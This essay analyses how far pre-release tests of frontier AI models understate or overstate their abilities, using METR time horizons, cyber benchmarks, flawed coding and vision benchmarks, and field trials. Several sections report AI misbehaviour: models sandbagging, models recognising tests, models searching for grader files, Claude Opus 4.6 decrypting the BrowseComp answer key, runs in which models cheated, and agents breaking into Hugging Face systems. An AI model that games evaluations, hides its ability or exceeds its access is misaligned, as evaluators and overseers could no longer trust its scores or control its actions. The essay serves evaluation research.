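| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two large software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. On each project, an earlier checkpoint of the model failed all three attempts and a later checkpoint failed both of its attempts. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on each project, or up to 78% if only the later checkpoint's two attempts count. METR used these projects as a supplementary check and also judged how far the model got, which is more informative than a count of failures.

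Testing a model on more tasks puts a tighter limit on its average success rate, but not on its success rate at each task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 20 dangerous tasks and fails all 200. Its average success rate is almost certainly below 1.5%, but it could still succeed 26% of the time on any one task. The average may therefore be the wrong number for someone worried about a particular kind of attack.

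These limits apply only to the prompt, scaffold and token budget that the tester used. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time in the tester's scaffold and 25% of the time in a better one. In ten attempts, the tester would see no successes about 60% of the time, and would then probably report that the model could not do the task. A user with the better scaffold would have a 90% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Running the original test 300 times would measure the 5% rate more precisely but would not help estimate the 25% rate.

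### Early verdicts on GPT-4 and o3

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, includes one of the first outside assessments of a model's dangerous abilities. The team that later became METR concluded from preliminary experiments that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown on its own. The team had only early versions and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to the weaknesses the team had seen, such as a longer context. The test was therefore weak, but nobody has since shown that GPT-4 could do these things, so the conclusion seems to have been right.

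The same system card also says that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting software vulnerabilities. A year later, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 a simple scaffold, a set of tools and published descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them, but only 7% without the descriptions. The original assessment was too narrow because it did not account for how much tools and written descriptions would help. But the 7% figure suggests it was about right for attackers who have to find the weakness themselves. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4 in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference between the original assessment and the later results.

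An early score can also be too high. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark. When o3 was released the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more test-time compute, and the two organisations also used different sets of problems. OpenAI said that it had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. The two results may both be accurate, since they describe different versions tested under different conditions. Customers who relied on the December figure would have overestimated the product, but that figure was more informative than Epoch AI's about what OpenAI could achieve internally.

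### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026, the main problem with cyber tests was that they had become too easy for the models. In its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model scored close to the maximum on the company's cyber benchmarks. In March, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had rated 14 of them high-severity. The tests were too narrow for a score near 100% to predict whether the model would find two vulnerabilities, 22 or 200.

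Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, and Anthropic warned that this weakness was unlikely to last long. In April, the company reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 181 working attacks in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model specifically for this and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company had predicted the direction of the change correctly. The March result was a sound measurement of Opus 4.6, but a forecaster who used it to predict the next model's success rate would have greatly underestimated it.

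Other testers also ran out of difficult tasks. According to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thinks the remaining tests cover only basic skills and are "very far away" from showing whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

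METR had seen that its own tasks were approaching a similar limit. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Luck inflates these estimates, because the composite uses whichever agent happened to do best on each task, and some of the runs may have involved cheating. METR used the composite to show that scores well above that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were still possible, but it also showed roughly where the tasks would stop being useful.

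In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's revised set of tasks could measure. METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". The set had so few longer tasks that models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours could get nearly the same results. The lower bound was correct, but the test could not show how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessors.

The available numbers can't show whether METR's worst-case forecast for April 2026, a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, was too low. Mythos Preview's measured horizon was longer, but the forecast was for OpenAI's models, and METR changed its tasks between the forecast and the measurement. The change raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, and the same proportional increase would raise the worst-case forecast to about 21 hours.

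METR's assessment of the dangers has held up better. It had judged that models from the following six months were unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and nothing published since suggests that OpenAI's models did. Anthropic employees claimed a twelvefold gain in polls, but that was for a later Anthropic model.

### GPT-6 Astra and the verdicts that erred on the side of caution

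OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case in which a pre-release verdict held up. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, a model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

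In August 2026, while testing continued, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. By the time it released Astra in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

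The main independent evidence came in December, when UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, it had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The formula for failures also applies to successes, so 11 successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, at 95% confidence.

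These results are close to what the second condition for the Critical level describes, with important differences. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The network also had no human defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that UK AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' behaviour suggested further abilities that the test had not measured.

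UK AISI's own forecast was less accurate. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The setup error made the test easier than the version the prediction was about, so this is a weaker example of a failed forecast. Even so, the fastest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens. The planned versions, with one starting point outside the network and one inside, should show how much the extra access helped.

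Pre-release judgements can also be too cautious. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would misuse it. It released the full model that November, saying it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had misjudged whether people would misuse the model, or at least how soon, more than what the model could write.

Overestimates of a dangerous ability are much harder to prove than underestimates, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Developers also restrict models they consider dangerous, so fewer people can test whether the restrictions were necessary. A list of known errors will therefore contain more underestimates than overestimates, even if developers make both equally often.

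### The case against company tests

Commentators have argued that the tests themselves are often poor. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) mainly criticizes developers for not explaining why their results show that a model is safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests that OpenAI reported, but the company did not explain why it still judged the model to be below its threshold for serious risk. Google DeepMind gave no human comparison for its biology tests and did not say what result would change its mind.

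Stein-Perlman's second complaint is weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. He accepts there may be a good reason for this but thinks Anthropic should have explained it.

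The scoring rule made a large difference in Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both numbers are legitimate, but a reader who saw only the first could not tell how often the model could succeed if allowed to try again. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, reasoning that people could probably improve a 10% success rate fairly easily. It later reported results from single attempts.

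Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that large gaps have occurred at several leading companies, but they cannot support his broader claim that reported abilities are substantially weaker than real ones overall. A low score also does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. In one of his examples, Google raised the result on Meta's cyber test from 5% to 100%. By his account, Meta was still correct that the model lacked dangerous abilities, but had reached that conclusion for a bad reason.

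The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider problem it calls the evaluation gap, in which pre-release test results do not reliably show how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. This gap can arise because a test was too easy, its questions had leaked into the training data, or the test left out the awkward parts of real work. Unlike the elicitation gap, it can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is.

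In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late, because the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research points out that no test of a final version could have caught this.

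### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's third objection is that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that a model might use this to deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or to behave more safely than it otherwise would. Only sandbagging would lower an estimate of ability.

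Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a rate of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had seen. These rates depend heavily on which tests researchers use, so they are better evidence of a trend than of how often a model would recognise some other test.

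There is much less evidence that awareness of being tested has lowered ability scores. In the experiments Hobbhahn describes, models behaved worse when researchers removed this awareness and better when they added it, but these experiments measured conduct rather than skill. A model that searches for the grading script is usually trying to get a higher score than it deserves, which would make the estimate of its ability too high.

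METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by examining the written reasoning from 81 runs. A monitoring program checked 51 of them and flagged seven, all of which turned out to be false alarms, and METR's staff read the other 30 themselves. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it was equally good here, finding nothing in 51 runs still allows for sandbagging in up to about 7% of similar runs:

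*1 − 0.79p = 0.05^(1/51), so p ≈ 7%*

A rate of 7% would have little effect on a time horizon. The more serious worry is that a model might sandbag without writing down its reasoning, or might sandbag only on the most dangerous tasks, which METR's sample did not include. METR thought sandbagging was unlikely, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models, but described its evidence as weak.

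Researchers disagree about how much test results can still be trusted. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching, NPR reports. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that the evidence is still fairly strong that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. If Mallen is right, a low score today is more likely to come from ordinary elicitation mistakes than from deliberate underperformance.

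### What developers have offered in reply

Developers accept some of the criticism. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff members have office space and can use internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio has more limited access and needs permission to publish.

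The first major result of this arrangement was the assessment, described earlier, of faster progress at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Closer access can therefore improve an outside group's estimate without making it easier for readers to check.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The evaluators cannot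 use the company's internal chat system, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to.

These first projects at OpenAI mostly test whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, so they will reveal little about whether its test scores understate the models' abilities. To find that out, an outside group would need to see OpenAI's best internal scaffolds and its unpublished results with different token budgets. The group could then check the kind of assurance that METR had to accept for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

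The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal ones but can't replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. Experience with a model does help a great deal with elicitation, but METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from Sonnet 3.6, so internal teams don't always get the best results from their own models.

### Margins for missed ability

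A developer can allow for imperfect tests by leaving a margin, so that safeguards start before a measured score reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, expressed this margin in effective compute, which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. The company planned to test at every fourfold increase and to set its warning level about a factor of six below the dangerous one. A model's effective compute could therefore grow almost fourfold between tests, leaving only a factor of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) for abilities that the test had missed.

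That remainder looks small beside the measured gains. Most of the methods in the survey by Davidson and colleagues improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and UK AISI puts the likely benefit of elicitation at five to twenty times. The comparison is a little unfair, because a careful developer would already have used many of those methods in its own test. But missing a single method of average strength could have used up the whole allowance. The version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 relies on periodic risk reports that explain the company's judgement, instead of on a fixed multiple.

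Google DeepMind also started with fixed intervals. Under its 2024 framework, it aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions set "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level between tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no numerical margin. Testers are supposed to approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of the model with the best available tools, and in practice the company has applied stronger safeguards when it could not rule out a dangerous level. For Astra, that judgement gave OpenAI a few weeks to tighten security before it reached its final verdict.

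UK AISI recommends retesting whenever the risk may have changed, not only for new models. Its examples include new tools, longer context windows, the opening of a fine-tuning service, and outside progress such as a better agent scaffold, which can raise a model's abilities without any action by its developer. A rule based only on training compute would not trigger retesting in any of these cases.

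The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers sign voluntarily, has the most explicit elicitation requirements, though it gives no figures for them. Signatories agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and to adjust test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning where appropriate. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario they are testing, and give the model at least the tools that real users will have. Their safety margins must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, and the code suggests considering how accurate similar past assessments have been.

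None of these frameworks bases its margin on measured elicitation gaps. METR's worst-case forecast came closest, but it used data on past rates of improvement, and its allowance for missed elicitation relied on OpenAI's assurances. A developer could calculate a better margin by retesting its models from a year ago with today's methods and recording how much each score rises. Suppose five old models gained 4, 6, 9, 15 and 30 points. A margin equal to the average gain, 12.8 points, would have been too small for two of the five, so a cautious developer would choose a margin closer to 30.

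## Evidence that test scores overstate ability

A test score can be too high, and a safety margin only allows for scores that are too low. A model may have copied an answer, or produced work that passes an automatic check but that nobody would use. Retesting with better tools and larger budgets will not reveal these errors and may add to them, because a model with more time has more chances to find answers to copy.

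### Broken tasks and leaked solutions

Until early 2026, AI developers commonly reported programming ability as a score on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 faults from real software. That February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of programming ability.

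Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them. The audit found at least 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the set. If their tests rejected every solution written without knowledge of the original fix, a flawless programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score 83.6%, while a model that remembered the original fixes could score 100%. In practice, some correct solutions would match by luck and pass. But once scores reach the low eighties, further gains could come from remembering more of the fixes as easily as from better programming.

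A fix can also pass sound tests and still be unusable. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of short research notes, software maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean usable fixes for only about 40% of the problems. METR limits its warning about overestimating agents to those working "without more elicitation or human feedback". A new employee's first draft often needs changes too, and agents might have corrected many of the rejected fixes if they had received a reviewer's comments.

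### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Its designers encrypted the published answers so that models would not find them by accident. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with several agents working together, Anthropic found 11 problems on which the model had obtained answers from benchmark material. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, says that most of these were ordinary leaks, such as research papers that quoted the questions.

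In two runs, however, the model suspected that its question came from a benchmark and tried to identify which one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, it ruled out another benchmark after checking 122 of that benchmark's questions, then found BrowseComp's encryption method and password in public code. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found another copy and wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 answers.

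Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the model still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, 5 of 11 flagged answers were still correct, and Anthropic lowered the score from 82.62% to 82.07%. These corrections cover only the cases that Anthropic's software caught, and an earlier version had missed several. Even so, someone who heard only that the model had broken into the answer key would greatly overestimate how much it gained. The incident is also evidence of skill in programming and investigation, which BrowseComp was not designed to measure.

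### Questions about missing pictures

A model can also score well by exploiting clues in the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions from six benchmarks of visual understanding, first with the images or videos and then without them. They did not tell the models that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. Medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable.

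Some of the score a model keeps without images comes from guessing. If a model scores 60% on a four-option test with images and 45% without them, it keeps 75% of its score, but random answers would score 25% on average. Of the 35 points it earns above guessing, 20, or 57%, do not depend on the images, which is still a serious fault in a test of vision.

Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed, to score as high as possible without vision. On questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model had come out a year before the benchmark, so it had probably not memorised the questions in advance. The trained model seems to have learned which answers tend to go with which wording.

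Designers often look for such clues by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. That check may miss many of them. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues asked it to guess than when they did not mention that the image was missing and let it describe one that did not exist. A comparison with doctors on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray, though the model may still use the image when it has one.

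### GPT-4 and the bar exam

An accurate score can still mislead if it is compared with an unrepresentative group. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that this percentile appeared to be based on people who took the exam in February. They tend to score lower, and many had already failed the exam the previous July.

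Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 69th percentile of July candidates at best, about the 62nd of first-time takers, and about the 48th of those who passed. On the essays, which are closest to a lawyer's ordinary work, it scored at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. He also questioned how OpenAI's graders had marked the essays. GPT-4 probably did reach the pass mark, which was a remarkable result in 2023, but the "top 10%" claim suggested that it was better than most practising lawyers had been when they qualified.

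### What to do with a run in which the model cheated

The BrowseComp correction was straightforward because Anthropic could rerun the affected questions without the leaks. A tester who cannot do that must decide how to count runs in which a model cheated, and that choice can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

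Each way of scoring these runs assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes that it could not have done any of the tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it could have done them all. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as on other tasks of the same length, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Anthropic's reruns suggest that the true share can fall between none and all, since Opus 4.6 solved 73% of its flagged problems without cheating and Sonnet 4.6 solved 45%.

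METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times its lowest, a gap of roughly four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice of how to treat cheating changed the estimate by a factor of only about 1.5. Sol, the stronger model, fails few of METR's shorter tasks, so a handful of runs on the longest ones largely determine where its curve crosses 50%. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the longest horizon METR trusts its tasks to measure. The lowest is within that range, but its assumption about cheating may still be wrong, and METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

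### Programmers working with AI

Even an accurate score on well-designed tasks may not predict how much a model helps people. The best-known evidence is METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on software projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest.

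METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour, and the programmers' tasks took about two hours on average. The benchmark therefore suggested that the model could do a good share of the work, but usually not a whole task alone. Much of the difficulty in these projects came from unwritten standards and from knowledge that the programmers had and the model lacked. AI slowed the programmers down, but after the trial they estimated that it had saved them 20% of their time, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which employees report large gains.

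How well the programmers used the tools is disputed. More than half had never used Cursor before the trial, although nearly all had used a language model. The only programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, but this is only one case and so weak evidence. The trial therefore measured AI as these programmers used it in early 2025, when the models were much weaker than today's.

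In METR's follow-up, the programmers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI tended to drop out. The hours spent on each task were also hard to measure because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some programmers now run several agents at once. For example, a programmer might start three agents on three tasks and read email while they work.

In November, METR described a pilot with a different design. Participants all had eight hours of active time to do the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants could not pick tasks that suited AI, and counting only active time avoids some of the problems caused by parallel agents. But the pilot compares two models, so it cannot show how either compares with no AI.

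### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models had been scoring very well on written biology tests, and safety researchers feared that the models would let untrained people do work that normally requires expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

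Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 6 in favour of the AI group, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled the chance of finishing. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit, but it provides little evidence about a modest one.

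The trial also measured the novices' skill as much as the models' ability. A beginner may not know which detail to mention when a procedure goes wrong, may not recognise a bad answer, and may carry out good advice badly. An expert, or a novice with months of practice, might have got much more from the same models. Hong and colleagues expect results to change as models and people's skill in using them improve. The trial is still far more relevant than any written test for estimating what beginners could do in the summer of 2025.

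### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update found that agents' time horizon on tasks that a program can check was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. Agents did worse on tasks that need judgment. Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks because those are easy to score, so their scores mainly reflect the work that models do best.

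Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He cites differences that METR had listed between its tasks and real work. METR's original tasks were scored automatically and never involved other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and few had severe penalties for a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that workers often have to decide what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

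The longest horizons are also based on little data. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but measured how long people take on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. These problems mean a horizon could be too high or too low, whereas the choice of checkable tasks makes it too high as a guide to ordinary work.

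Models score lower on more open-ended tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science problems and 25% on research tasks. The need for judgment may not explain the whole gap, since the research tasks may also be harder in other ways.

METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, helps separate the two explanations because anyone can check a result by timing the training run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already very fast entry. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation in timing. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that human contributors need about 16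 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, so $10,000 of their work might have produced about 4%.

The agents were therefore less cost-effective than people, even though their work was easy to check. The contest required good new ideas, and people had already found the obvious ones. But METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggests that agents are improving at this kind of work too.

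Forecasters need to know whether agents are improving as quickly on tasks that need judgment as on checkable tasks. Suppose an agent's horizon on judgment tasks is a tenth of its horizon on checkable ones. If both double every 3.6 months, the judgment horizon stays about a year behind. If it grows more slowly, the gap widens and a benchmark becomes a worse guide every year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. It describes experiments that include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop with AI managers.

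### Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Naam, claims the largest overestimate. It compares time horizons based on benchmarks with horizons based on records of what employees at OpenAI and Google asked AI agents to do. At an 80% success rate, the real-work horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, which also ran ahead of events in other respects, are more than 100 times as long as his real-work figures.

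Nobody has measured the benchmark horizons of these models directly, so Naam infers them from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. He then compares the inferred horizons with the companies' own data. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

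Naam acknowledges that a hundredfold error matters less when abilities grow exponentially, because seven doublings would make up for it. His case for slower progress therefore depends on the growth rate. Between June and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would imply. If that continues, the delay between the benchmark forecasts and performance on real work will keep growing.

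### How much of the gap is real

Part of the 33-fold difference comes from whose working time is used. METR times capable newcomers to a project, while OpenAI estimates how long people take to do the kind of work OpenAI does. Naam cites an estimate that experts in a field can be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining differences would be about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. He is right that this does not remove the gap, but it could account for more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

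Failures that have nothing to do with a model's ability also shorten its 80% horizon proportionally more than its 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on clear, well-prepared tasks, but in daily use 15% of requests fail whatever the model does, because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool breaks. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others (0.80 ÷ 0.85). On the kind of curve METR uses, its 80% horizon falls from 2 hours to about 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls from 10 hours to about 6.6. Naam corrects for failures of this kind and says that the uncertainty does not change his main conclusions, but the example shows how strongly an 80% horizon depends on the size of the correction.

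OpenAI's figures suggest that length matters less in real work than on METR's tasks. If we place the two October results at 3 and 6 hours, a curve of METR's type through them crosses 50% success at about 2 hours 20 minutes and 80% at about 17 minutes, a factor of eight. The kind of work may predict success better than length does, and a single time horizon for "real work" hides differences between kinds of work, just as a benchmark does. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

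The slow trend has more than one possible cause. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. That choice could also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September edition, reports that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the September charts left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Messy work probably produces more of those cases, so the true success rate could be lower than the charted rate.

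Ordinary users also make little effort to elicit a model's full ability. A busy researcher may write two lines of instructions, make one attempt and take over when it goes wrong, rather than try other prompts or pick the best of ten results. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so the agents often needed help, but a little help could turn a likely failure into a success. Naam's horizons are therefore good estimates of what agents do as people currently use them, but a lower bound on what the same models could do with better instructions and more attempts.

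People who know these agents' failure rates still value them highly. In a small poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Their employer pays the bills and the question was hypothetical, so this is weak evidence of how much the agents speed up research. But the poll does show that a tool can be useful even if it cannot be left alone for 20 minutes with 80% reliability.

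In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as confirmation that AI is already speeding up its own development. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published comparable data on everyday work, and METR's main public measure cannot settle the question. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR warned that this measure consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, but could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

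### Typical performance and best-case performance

A test score can overstate what most people get from a model and understate what a skilled, well-funded user could get from it. Typical performance is the average result on the tasks people bring, with the instructions and effort they normally provide. Best-case performance is the result that a skilled, well-funded user can reach on a task of their choice. A benchmark score usually falls between the two, because benchmark tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and testers make less effort than the most determined user.

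A hypothetical model scores 60% on a benchmark of checkable tasks, with one attempt at each. At a company, only 40% of the work is checkable, and hurried instructions lower the model's success rate on that work to 50%. The rest needs judgment, and the model succeeds on 15% of it. Its overall success rate at the company is therefore 29% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15%), less than half its benchmark score. However, an attacker who picks one checkable task on which the model has a 60% chance per attempt, and makes five independent attempts, has a 99% chance of at least one success.

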